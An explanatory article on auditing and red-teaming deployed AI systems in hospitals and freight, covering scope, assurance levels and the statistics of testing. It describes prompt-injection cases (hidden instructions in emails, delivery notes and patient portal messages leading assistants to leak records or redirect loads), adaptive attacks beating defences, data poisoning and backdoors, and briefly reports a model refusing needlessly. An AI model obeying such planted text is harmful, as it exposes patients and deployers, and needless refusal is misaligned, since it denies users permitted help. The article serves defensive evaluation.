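# Security audits and red-teaming of deployed AI systems in critical industries

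## What is the difference between a security audit and red-teaming?

Security audits and red-teaming are both older than modern AI, and both are used to check whether an AI system could do harm in the organisation that uses it. In a security audit, an examiner compares a system or an organisation with stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries, with authorisation or at least in good faith, and look for ways to make the system fail.

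People use the terms "security audit" and "red-teaming" loosely, along with "evaluation", "impact assessment" and "assurance". In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) warned that these terms risk losing their meaning because people so often swap them. This confusion matters in practice. For a hospital manager, hearing that a vendor "red-teamed" its product is quite different from hearing that the product passed an audit, and neither means that the product is safe.

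### AI systems in critical industries

An industry is critical when its failure would hurt people well beyond its customers. A 2001 US statute, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, applies the word to systems and assets whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Hospitals fit this definition because their loss would harm public health, and large freight networks fit because their loss would harm the economy.

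A deployed AI system consists of a model and the instructions, data, tools, permissions, software and staff around it. The developer builds the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital or trucking company, puts it to use. Microsoft's training material *What is AI red teaming?* distinguishes between testing a language model alone and testing the application around it. When Microsoft tested its Bing Chat search assistant, the team had to test both the underlying GPT-4 model and the application's own safeguards. Even a change to the system message, the standing instructions that the application gives the model, can change the responses enough that testers must start again.

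One way to attack such a system is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in the system's input to make it follow the attacker's instructions. This works because a language model receives both its operator's instructions and the material it has to process as text, with nothing that reliably separates the two. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes an office assistant that can read and send emails and look up private company data. An attacker hides instructions in an email, and the assistant follows them, finding the data and sending it out. At a freight company, instructions hidden in a delivery note could similarly make an AI system redirect a load.

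In data poisoning, an attacker plants false or manipulated material in a system's training data or in the sources it consults. A corrupted dosing guideline in a hospital's reference library could reach every doctor who asks about that drug. Records can also leak without an attacker, for instance when a chatbot mixes up two patients with similar names. Excessive permissions, meaning access the task does not need, make each of these failures worse. An assistant that can edit records as well as read them, for example, may change a patient's treatment in addition to exposing private data.

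### Four kinds of examination

Penetration testing and certification are close relatives of the security audit and red-teaming, and buyers often confuse all four.

| | Question | Yardstick | Method | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | Do the controls meet the criteria? | A law, standard or policy, fixed beforehand | Examining records, settings and logs; interviews; sample checks | How far the evidence met the criteria |
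| Penetration test | Can a skilled attacker break into this target in the time allowed? | The target's own security features | Attempted break-in within agreed limits | A list of exploitable weaknesses |
| Red-teaming | How could an adversary make this system fail? | A threat model and a definition of failure | Simulated attacks on software and sometimes on staff | Demonstrated failures and their effects |
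| Certification | Does this product or organisation conform to the standard? | A published standard | An outside body's review of audit or test results | A formal statement of conformity |

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *security audit* as an independent review of a system's records and activities. The reviewer judges whether the controls are adequate, checks compliance with policy, looks for breaches and recommends changes. This review is an audit because it measures the system against fixed requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, requires them to exist before the audit starts, so that the auditor knows what evidence to collect.

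A penetration tester has a defined technical target and limited time. Several of the seven definitions in NIST's *penetration testing* entry include specific constraints on the assessors. A red team has a wider brief. NIST's *red team* entry defines it as a group authorized to imitate an adversary's attack on the security of a whole enterprise. *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises*, in myctrl.tools' copy of the US government's catalogue of security controls, extends these exercises to business functions and social engineering (deceiving staff). NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry is much looser. It covers any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and with the developer's help, and doesn't require testers to imitate an adversary.

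Certification is a statement based on other people's examinations, and ISO/IEC uses the word only for statements by third parties. Under its standard, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

A few more terms apply to every kind of test. The scope lists the components, versions, risks and period that a test covers, and those it leaves out. A threat model states who might attack, what they can reach and what they want. The access level is how much the tester may see, from just the public interface to internal code, records and staff. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An assurance level grades how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

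### Who does the testing

ISO/IEC classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to the product. The provider performs first-party assessment, a customer or user performs second-party assessment, and someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user performs third-party assessment. Neither the developer nor the deployer of an AI system can therefore perform a third-party assessment of it.

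Whether an examiner is a first or second party depends on what is being examined. A hospital that tests a vendor's chatbot before buying it is a second party. When the hospital examines its own use of that chatbot, it is a first party and also the auditee, the organisation under audit. If it hires an outside consultant for that examination but controls the consultant's work, ISO/IEC still classes the result as first-party. The label "external" on a report is therefore weak evidence of independence, which also depends on who chose and paid the examiner.

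Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree. At the low end, a company's own developers test what they built. In the middle, a reasonably disinterested team does the work, perhaps an internal audit department or a contractor who accepts limits on what it may publish. At the high end, outsiders choose their own questions and describe their findings as they see fit. These outsiders have the most freedom to raise concerns but often the least access. Bogen explained in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025), a talk on the same research, that they may be unable to check whether the data a company gives them is accurate.

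Her other dimension is scope, and it runs from broad to narrow:

- Exploratory work searches for harms without a fixed list.
- Structured work goes through a set list of harms.
- Focused work investigates one harm, or one procedural requirement, ideally by several methods.
- Specific work checks one metric or one claim.

Red-teaming can fall almost anywhere on this scale. Some organisations use it to discover unforeseen harms, which requires varied testers who are free to explore. Others use it to check whether one safeguard holds, which requires specialists and a set protocol. A law that requires only "red-teaming" does not specify which of these a company must do. A broad approach can be useful in medicine. Bogen cites an open-ended study of a hospital AI system, which showed how much depended on the nurses who interpreted and passed on its recommendations. A metric chosen in advance would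 probably have missed this.

### One hospital chatbot, examined four ways

Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot that answers doctors' and nurses' questions about patients. It searches the patient records, including letters from outside clinics and messages that patients send through an online portal. It writes summaries for staff and drafts replies to patients, which a nurse checks before sending. (The hospital and all the results below are imaginary.)

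A security auditor would start with criteria, such as the hospital's access policy and the security terms of its contract with the vendor. She would compare staff accounts with job roles, read the access logs, and ask who approves changes to the chatbot's instructions. She would then report which criteria the hospital met and which it didn't. For example, she might find that 58 of 60 sampled accounts had the right permissions, that the other two belonged to people who had left, and that nobody reviewed changes to the instructions.

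A penetration tester would get two weeks and a defined target, such as the login page and the software link between the chatbot and the records database. The tester's report might show that any logged-in user could fetch records from a ward where they did not work, rate the severity of the flaw and suggest a fix. The assignment would not include testing whether a busy nurse would notice an error in one of the chatbot's summaries.

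A red team would start from an adversary's goal, in this case obtaining one particular patient's record, and the hospital would set up a dummy patient for the test. The testers might pose as another patient and send a portal message containing hidden instructions. They could report that in 4 of 50 attempts the chatbot put the dummy patient's details into its draft reply, and that a nurse sent one of those drafts. This finding involves flaws in both the software and the working routine, and it would have fallen outside both the auditor's sample and the penetration tester's target.

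A certification body might examine the hospital against ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security that IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) lists among the common certification programmes. The certificate would state that the hospital's management system conforms to the standard within a named scope, which might not include the chatbot. The hospital could hold a valid certificate, do well in its audit and still have the leak that the red team found, without anyone having made a mistake.

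### What a finding proves, and what a pass proves

One successful attack proves that a failure is possible, however good the system's documentation is. It does not by itself show how often the failure would occur or how easily a real attacker could cause it, especially if the testers had access that an outsider would lack.

A failed red-team attack proves much less than a successful one. CSET compares red-teaming to hiring people to break into a bank vault. If they get in, the vault has a weakness. If they fail, the bank has some evidence that its defences work, but only against the methods the team could use. A team with lockpicks and rope learns little about whether someone could persuade an employee to open the door.

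Failed attacks are weaker evidence of security when the target is a language model, because the model may give different outputs to the same input. As Microsoft notes, an attack can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails in all *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of going unnoticed in 100 attempts and about a 5% chance in 300. This calculation applies only to the attack the testers thought of, and someone who finds a better one will have a different *p*.

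Passing an audit means that the evidence the auditor examined met the criteria. If the criteria are weak, a pass provides little assurance, however carefully the auditor worked. Bogen gives the example of New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent audits of automated hiring tools. The auditors compare the rates at which a tool selects people from different demographic groups. The results are easy to compare across companies, but the method is poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination, and experts dispute how much the metric reveals. An audit can also stall when there are no agreed criteria. Bogen describes how the lender Upstart and the monitor reviewing its lending model reached an impasse over how to judge whether a less discriminatory model was available.

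The US telecommunications agency NTIA encountered the same problem when it asked the public about AI accountability. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* records that commenters disagreed on whether independent audits were possible before there were agreed criteria. Some warned of rote checklists and "audit-washing", the use of an audit to make poor practice look respectable. Narrow criteria can still be useful. After the Gender Shades study measured the error rates of commercial face-analysis software by gender and skin tone, three major providers substantially reduced the disparities, and the researchers credited the defined metric. An auditor can also check things that an attack does not test, such as whether the hospital keeps the logs it would need to notice a leak.

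### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian troops and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. Armies also came to value red teams for criticising their own side's thinking. After the 1973 Yom Kippur War took Israel by surprise, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view.

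The US National Security Agency applied red-teaming to computers in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators play attackers against classified systems. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, security teams increasingly tested buildings and employees as well as computer systems. AI developers later borrowed the term from computer security. In August 2023, the White House co-hosted a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. Their tasks included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number.

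In *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (2023), Jessica Ji of CSET argued that the term "red-teaming" had narrowed when applied to AI. Typing prompts until a chatbot misbehaves is closer to stress-testing software than to imitating an attack. It leaves out AI systems that take no written prompts, and it favours safety, meaning less harm from misuse or malfunction, over security, meaning defence against malicious actors, who can copy a model or extract data through a connected program. Ji acknowledged that Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA tested more widely than this. Google's list included model theft and backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger word. Other companies might lack the money or staff to do the same.

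A year later, CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reported that the narrow meaning had largely displaced the broader one. At that summer's DEF CON, most people took "AI red-teaming" to mean prompting a language model. The contest there had become more rigorous. Entrants tested one model against its published documentation and had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. CSET concluded that prompt testing and attacks on the surrounding software need different skills and settings, and that neither can replace the other.

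Prompt testing would matter for the hospital chatbot, because instructions can be hidden in the text of a patient's message. The problem arises when a vendor tests only the model and the hospital assumes the result also covers the records, the permissions and the nurses. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) raises in its subtitle the suspicion that red-teaming may give false reassurance.

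Majumdar and colleagues want to restore the older, wider meaning. They would keep red-teaming of the model and add red-teaming of the whole system at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. A hospital that did this might decide that its chatbot has no need to read every record, which would remove a risk that no later prompt test could. Findings about the model would feed into the assessment of the system, and the reverse. The authors also recommend:

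- studying failures that arise only when components interact, and building threat models for them;
- pairing red-teaming with ordinary testing;
- setting up shared channels for reporting flaws, as software companies have;
- watching for changes in behaviour after launch.

They argue from history and experience in computer security, without a trial to show that the wider exercise finds more problems. They concede that methods from computer security may not carry over to systems whose behaviour is partly random. If red-teaming covers everything from the first idea to the deletion of old data, it also becomes hard to distinguish from risk management in general, and a buyer learns even less than before from the claim "we red-teamed it". CSET would instead keep red-teaming as a single phase of a larger testing process and give it a shared definition that covers both safety and security.

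The critics agree more closely that organisations should report what they did. In their DEF CON 34 poster, *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, Ji and Shea-Blymyer still found that red-teaming lacked sufficient scientific grounding and that its reports were inconsistent. They consider the problem especially urgent now that red teams have begun to test agentic systems, which take actions as well as answer questions.

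## What should an audit cover, and how long does its result hold?

An audit can cover the model alone, the whole deployed system, or the organisation that runs it. A wider scope covers more of the ways people could get hurt but needs more time and access, and even the widest leaves something out.

### Model, system and organisation

Testing only the model is the cheapest option. Testers send inputs through the developer's interface and grade the answers. Every buyer of the model can use the results, but they may not hold in a particular buyer's setting. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the prompt-injection figures that Anthropic published for its model Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. In a graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. The success rate reached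 78.6% within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards.

A test of the deployed system also covers what surrounds the model, such as how a patient's portal message reaches the chatbot in section 1's imaginary hospital. Testers need to examine the configuration that people actually use. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audits a widely used model that runs on people's own devices, in the configuration open to outside app developers. The model gave confident false answers when it should have been cautious, and refused when it didn't need to. The paper does not dispute the vendor's own results, which describe private configurations, so both sets of results can be correct.

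An audit of the organisation checks whether anyone reviews changes to a chatbot's instructions, closes the accounts of staff who leave, or knows how to switch the chatbot off. Testers who attack the chatbot for two weeks won't necessarily learn these things. An audit can also find AI tools that nobody listed for testing. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by the firm Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, warns that unofficial use of AI by staff creates blind spots for security teams. But an auditor who looks only at policies and interviews may find no problems even if the chatbot is leaking records.

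### Abstraction errors

An auditor can be right about everything she examined and still misjudge the risk if she treats a part, or a simplified version, as enough to judge the whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a system for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI, calls this an abstraction error. The paper describes four forms of the error, and each has a counterpart in a hospital or a freight company.

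- Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system while a riskier one runs elsewhere. A freight company might submit its customer chatbot for testing and forget the assistant in the dispatch office, which can change delivery addresses.
- Configuration drift means that the live system differs from the one the auditor examined, although the model is the same. Someone may have relaxed a filter, added a tool or changed which model answers which users.
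- Non-compositional safety means that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. Reading portal messages is harmless, and so is looking up records for a doctor. A chatbot that does both may carry out a stranger's instructions with a doctor's access.
- Boundary mismatch means that strong protection in one place hides weak protection in another. An AI company may guard its public service well and leave the stored model open to theft. A hospital may have a secure chatbot login and keep the conversation logs on an open shared drive.

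Conversely, a model with worrying tendencies may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls, so a bad result for the model doesn't prove that the system is unsafe.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the company as a whole as the most important level of analysis. They support this with reasoning and examples but don't measure how often abstraction errors occur. They accept that a single audit may concentrate on one component, as long as the auditor relates the conclusions to the larger picture. This flexibility matters for a hospital, which can't re-examine its entire organisation each time it buys software but can insist that auditors state in every report which part they examined.

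### What a scope statement fixes

A narrow audit does no harm if its readers know it was narrow. When they don't, people can argue about what a result applies to, as happened after a security test of the medical AI service Doctronic. A usable scope statement prevents many of these disputes. For the imaginary hospital's chatbot, it might contain the following entries.

| Item | Entry for the hospital chatbot |
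|---|---|
| Version and configuration | The exact model release, version 14 of the standing instructions, the vendor's input filter switched on |
| Connected data and tools | Reads patient records, outside letters and portal messages; drafts replies but can't send them or edit records |
| Threat model | Someone with a patient's portal account who wants another patient's record |
| Users | Doctors and day-shift nurses on two wards |
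| Exclusions, with reasons | Night shift (no time); the model's training data (the vendor refused access) |
| Criteria | Any detail about another patient in a draft counts as a failure, even if a nurse notices it |
| Dates | Tested 10 to 21 March; valid until 30 September or until a listed change |

An audit report has to name the exact version tested, because products with nearly the same name can behave very differently. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted results from a prompt-injection benchmark that gave attackers up to 15 attempts. Attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against the Sol variant of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. If a report names only "GPT-5.6", readers can't tell which variant was tested.

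An audit's criteria have to define failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gave models the same 90 prompts repeatedly and collected 9,000 answers from each model. It used three definitions of failure. The first covered only harmful answers, the second added answers to requests the model should have refused, and the third added gibberish. GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14% of its answers. Leaving out gibberish would therefore make GPT-OSS look better and hardly change Gemma's result. In a hospital, a garbled summary of a patient's allergies could be dangerous, so the narrowest definition would be a poor choice.

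An auditor's reason for leaving something out can be as informative as the omission itself. Brundage and colleagues want reports to say whether the auditor lacked the resources to examine it, it didn't apply, or the company denied access. They think AI auditors, like financial auditors, should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

They also want auditors to be free to adjust the scope when they find something unexpected, because a narrow scope can let a company meet the wording of a promise but not its purpose. Auditors can do this and still use fixed criteria if they record what changed and why. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the auditor followed a new lead or dropped an awkward question.

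### Components the deployer can't inspect

Much of a deployed system may belong to somebody else. A hospital that uses a chatbot over the internet has limited oversight of the model's training data, its behaviour and the computers it runs on. The chatbot's vendor may be in the same position if it rents the model from a developer. Plexal and GCSCC reported that 78% of the participants in their workshop had only limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain. They surveyed only 18 people from 13 organisations, so the percentage is a rough guide at best, though the participants came from relevant fields, including transport and logistics.

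The hidden parts include ordinary software. Development tools commonly fetch components from public collections and often update them automatically. In 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package that imitated a component of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI. The package stole data from the computers of people who installed it. Testing a chatbot with medical questions would not have revealed the malicious package. Attackers can also tamper with a model during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts it to a particular job. By then the model may already have passed its safety and security checks.

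A developer's own product may also be safer than the model it sells. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had issues in some areas of child safety. It had largely dealt with them by updating the standing instructions on claude.ai, its own chat service, and was still working on a fix in the training of future models. For a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again found that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved the handling of harmful requests. A hospital vendor that connects to the model directly writes its own instructions, so it may not get these improvements.

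To find out more, deployers can write security requirements into the contract, test components before using them, and ask for an AI bill of materials, which lists the models, datasets and software that make up a system. The list helps a hospital find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects its systems, but it depends on the supplier's honesty and doesn't show that the listed parts are safe. Deployers can also change vendors, as 28% of the workshop participants' organisations had done over trust or compliance problems.

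Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if that model has also been audited. This is persuasive for conclusions that depend on the model's behaviour, such as how often it invents a drug dose, but other conclusions depend on it much less. If the records database gives a chatbot only the file of the patient under discussion, the chatbot can't fetch another patient's file, even if an attacker instructs it to. A hospital's auditor can check that restriction without help from the model's developer. Deployers therefore have good reason to limit what a component can access when they can't inspect it.

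### Four levels of assurance

Two audits with the same scope can deserve different degrees of confidence if one auditor checked the evidence and the other relied on the company's claims. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this difference.

At AAL-1 (limited assurance), a small team examines one system. It can query several versions of the model, see the model's written reasoning, and switch filters on and off. It also reads a limited set of internal documents and interviews key staff, but largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. The team might report that it found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. It could not rule out an ability that takes more skill to draw out, or a second system that the company never mentioned. The paper acknowledges that some other fields would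 not count this as an audit.

At AAL-2, moderate assurance, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They see samples of training and testing logs, decision records, past incidents and the company's full safety cases. They interview staff in several departments and can test the model with all its safeguards removed. They repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they are examining is the one in use. They still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. They might conclude that the company's test results are reproducible and that it followed its release procedure for a particular product.

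AAL-3 (high assurance) requires full access to the models and training data and the authority to investigate anything in the company. Auditors watch major decisions as they happen. They assume that the monitoring works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. They could conclude that the company has not carried out any undisclosed training run above an agreed size. Even so, according to the paper, a very sceptical outsider would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

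AAL-4, very high assurance, draws on arms control verification, and auditors assume that the company will cheat whenever it can. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, test hardware for tampering and use records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. They could confirm that the company has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them. They would still have to trust that nobody has invented a completely new method of evasion or found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

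| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 |

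The paper calls its costs loose estimates with very high uncertainty, and both 2027 dates depend on large investments starting soon. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

### Using the levels in a hospital or freight company

Brundage and colleagues wrote the scheme for AI developers and say they don't discuss companies that only deploy other people's systems. Some of it has no obvious use outside an AI company. A hospital, for example, has no large training runs to declare and can't hand over the inner workings of a model it doesn't possess. Brundage and colleagues also assume that the auditee can afford high prices.

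The practice of stating what the auditor took on trust also works well for AI audits. Suppose a haulier uses an AI assistant that can redirect loads. An auditor could read the live permissions and logs herself, and compare what managers tell her with how dispatchers work on a night shift. That would give her something close to moderate assurance about the haulier's controls, but she might have only the vendor's summary of its own tests as evidence about the model. She should grade each conclusion separately, because a single grade for the whole audit would be misleading.

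Several of the AAL-2 checks would also work in a hospital with little change. An auditor can confirm that the tested configuration is the live one, repeat a sample of the vendor's tests on cases like the hospital's own, read incident reports, and interview people in different jobs. None of this requires access to the model's internals, but to repeat the tests, the auditor needs the vendor to explain how it ran them.

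### Why results expire

An audit describes a system as it was on certain dates. Brundage and colleagues warn that its conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

The most obvious reason an audit result stops describing the system in use is a new model, whether better or worse than the old one. The vendor may install it without any action by the hospital. In some published tests of medical AI, answers worsened after an update. Updates can also bring improvements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presents Claude Opus 5 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, and in the benchmark results that Schneier quoted, an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% with Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5.

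Changes around the model can matter as much as changes to the model itself. A hospital might rewrite the chatbot's instructions, connect a new source of records or give the chatbot new powers. Suppose the hospital lets the chatbot send routine replies without a nurse's check. In section 1's red-team exercise, the chatbot put private details into 4 of 50 drafts, and a nurse sent one of them. Without the nurse's check, all four would have gone out, even though the model and its instructions had stayed the same.

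A result can expire even if the system doesn't change, because someone discovers a new attack. New attacks most directly affect red-team findings and penetration tests, but they can also undermine an audit if the auditor wrote criteria that require protection only against attacks known at the time.

Brundage and colleagues propose attaching validity conditions to each result. A certificate would list the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it covers, along with the changes large enough to require a new review. After such a change, the certificate would be invalid until an auditor had completed the review. A fixed expiry date is a simpler safeguard. Other industries already have similar rules. In aviation, for example, an organisation must apply to amend its approval if its changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

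Things that change faster should be checked more often. The paper suggests examining slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident should trigger a separate review. Only automated monitoring can keep up with a system's day-to-day behaviour and settings. The hospital might review each year who may approve changes, run a new red-team test whenever the chatbot gains a data source, and automatically ask the chatbot about dummy patients every day, with an alert if the answers change.

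Nobody has yet agreed on how large a change must be to invalidate an audit result. If every adjustment counted, a frequently updated system might never hold a valid certificate, but if few did, a result could remain officially valid long after it had stopped being true. Deployers also may not know when a vendor changes the system. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies to warn their auditors of upcoming changes, and a hospital could demand the same warning in its contract. Daily test questions can reveal unannounced changes in behaviour, but only on the subjects they cover.

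### What 300 clean trials prove

Even while a result is current, a perfect score can leave room for many failures. Suppose the hospital draws 300 independent trials from the chatbot's ordinary use and finds no failures. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p*, take section 1's formula for the chance of seeing no failures, set it to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

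If the true rate were higher than this, a test of 300 trials would turn up at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A shortcut for the calculation, the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes it as very accurate for large samples. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications, and advised using it for more than 30 cases.

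The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. At 1%, a hospital with 100,000 conversations would have about 1,000 failures. A test with 300 clean trials can't rule out that many, though the true rate may be far lower. With 3,000 clean trials, the bound falls to 0.1%, or 100 failures. Lowering it to a single failure would take 300,000 clean trials, and someone would have to judge every answer.

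Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, ran into this problem when they trained a small model to write a more secure piece of code. In 2,000 trials, neither the original model nor the retrained one would typically fail, so the test couldn't show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand trials to show that it had. They then developed a method that needs fewer trials. It reverses the effect of the training to make the failure more common, measures that higher rate, and uses it to estimate the normal one. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate they measured directly. The method requires the full output probabilities of both versions of the model, so it suits developers and auditors of openly available models better than a hospital that rents a model.

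The 1% bound depends on how the hospital chose its trials. Thirty questions in ten wordings each are not 300 independent trials, and 300 questions written by the vendor's engineers would not represent ordinary use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that test questions can differ from real ones and that much of the risk often comes from the few questions most likely to cause a failure. An average failure rate of 0.5% could therefore mean a small risk for every patient, or near-certain failure for the one in 200 who has an unusual combination of drugs.

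Jones and colleagues tried to forecast such rare failures. They measured how likely each test question was to produce a bad answer, then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the worst cases in a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. These forecasts assumed that adversaries would not adapt.

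### Attackers who adapt

The 1% bound doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker, who studies the system's responses and changes the attack accordingly. The bound is an average over ordinary conversations, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Suppose one hidden instruction always makes the chatbot leak a record. No patient would write it by accident, so the hospital could test 300,000 ordinary conversations without a failure, while an attacker who found the instruction could succeed every time.

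The same problem affects tests that use a fixed collection of attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with ones that an automated attacker revised after seeing the results. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to 50.0% of the adaptive ones. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites similar results from earlier research, including a study in which adaptive attackers got past all eight defences they tried. It also considers attackers who develop an attack against one AI agent and reuse it on another. Such an attacker could practise elsewhere, so the hospital would have no failed attempts to notice.

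Recent models do much better against prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If these were independent trials, the rule of three would still allow a success rate of up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence, and that bound would apply only to attacks like those in the test.

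Success rates also depend on how many times an attacker tries. In the benchmark results that Schneier quoted, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol on 3.1% of single attempts and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the 15-attempt rate would have been about 38%. The gap suggests that some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. If so, a persistent attacker would do best to switch targets after a few failures. For such figures to be usable, testers need to report how many attempts they made on each target and whether they could revise the attack between attempts.

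## How is a test of a deployed AI system run?

Before a test, the testers and their client agree on which threats matter, what the testers may do and how much they may see. The testers then run the attacks, grade the results and write a report. Afterwards the client makes repairs, and the testers check whether the repairs worked. Outsiders seldom learn much about this process. Brundage and colleagues write that AI developers who show outside assessors non-public information usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms.

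Singapore has published an unusually detailed account of such testing. In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations that use or supply generative AI applications. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), 16 of the applications were already live, seven of them only in beta or for selected users. The testers had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed the application and test the whole application, not just the language model inside it.

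Some of the pairings were:

| Deployer | Tester | Application | What the testers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changi General Hospital | SoftServe | Summaries of colonoscopy and tissue reports | Accuracy of the extracted facts and the recommended follow-up |
| Synapxe | AIDX | HealthHub AI, a health chatbot | How well it blocked requests outside its policy |
| Changi Airport Group | PRISM Eval, Guardrails AI | AskMax, a "virtual concierge" chatbot | Unsafe content, and refusals of questions it should have answered |
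| Standard Chartered | PwC | Draft emails to wealth-management clients | Invented or contradictory statements, and consistency between drafts |
| MIND Interview | Fairly AI | Screening of job candidates | Differences in outcome by sex and race |
| Tookitaki | Resaro | Anti-money-laundering assistant | Whether amounts, dates and names were present and correct |

No freight company took part, so the airport was the closest the pilot came to logistics.

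The pilot is more useful for learning about test methods than for judging safety, because the organisers did not ask for the test results, so their report doesn't cover how well the applications performed. Most deployers were also more worried about mistakes than about attackers. Inaccurate output was a priority risk in 15 of the 17 cases, and security in three.

### Permission and threats

A red team needs permission before it starts, because its work can look just like a real attack. Its rules of engagement set out which systems the testers may attack, how and when. The US government's catalogue of security controls requires red-team exercises to follow such rules. For section 1's imaginary hospital, the rules might allow portal messages from a dummy patient but forbid any attempt to reach a real patient's record. If the chatbot runs on the vendor's computers, the hospital would need the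 vendor's permission too.

Testers then decide what to test. Singapore's AI Safety Institute advises them to identify the risks relevant to the system and decide how much testing those risks call for (*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, 2026).

Some pairs in the Singapore pilot, including PwC and Standard Chartered, started from a comprehensive list of AI risks and rated each one for the application. This approach suits a bank that has to satisfy regulators. Others, including the airport's testers, first asked what mattered most to the deployer and the people affected. That was often faster, but the deployer might later have to justify what it had left out.

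The resulting threat models varied widely. CheckMate, which runs a service for checking suspicious messages, worried that attackers would try to make the service label a scam as genuine or knock it offline. At a high-tech manufacturer, the firm Vulcan tried to make an internal chatbot disclose confidential designs and its own hidden instructions. AI Verify Foundation reported that testers red-teamed internal applications where a malicious insider could do serious harm.

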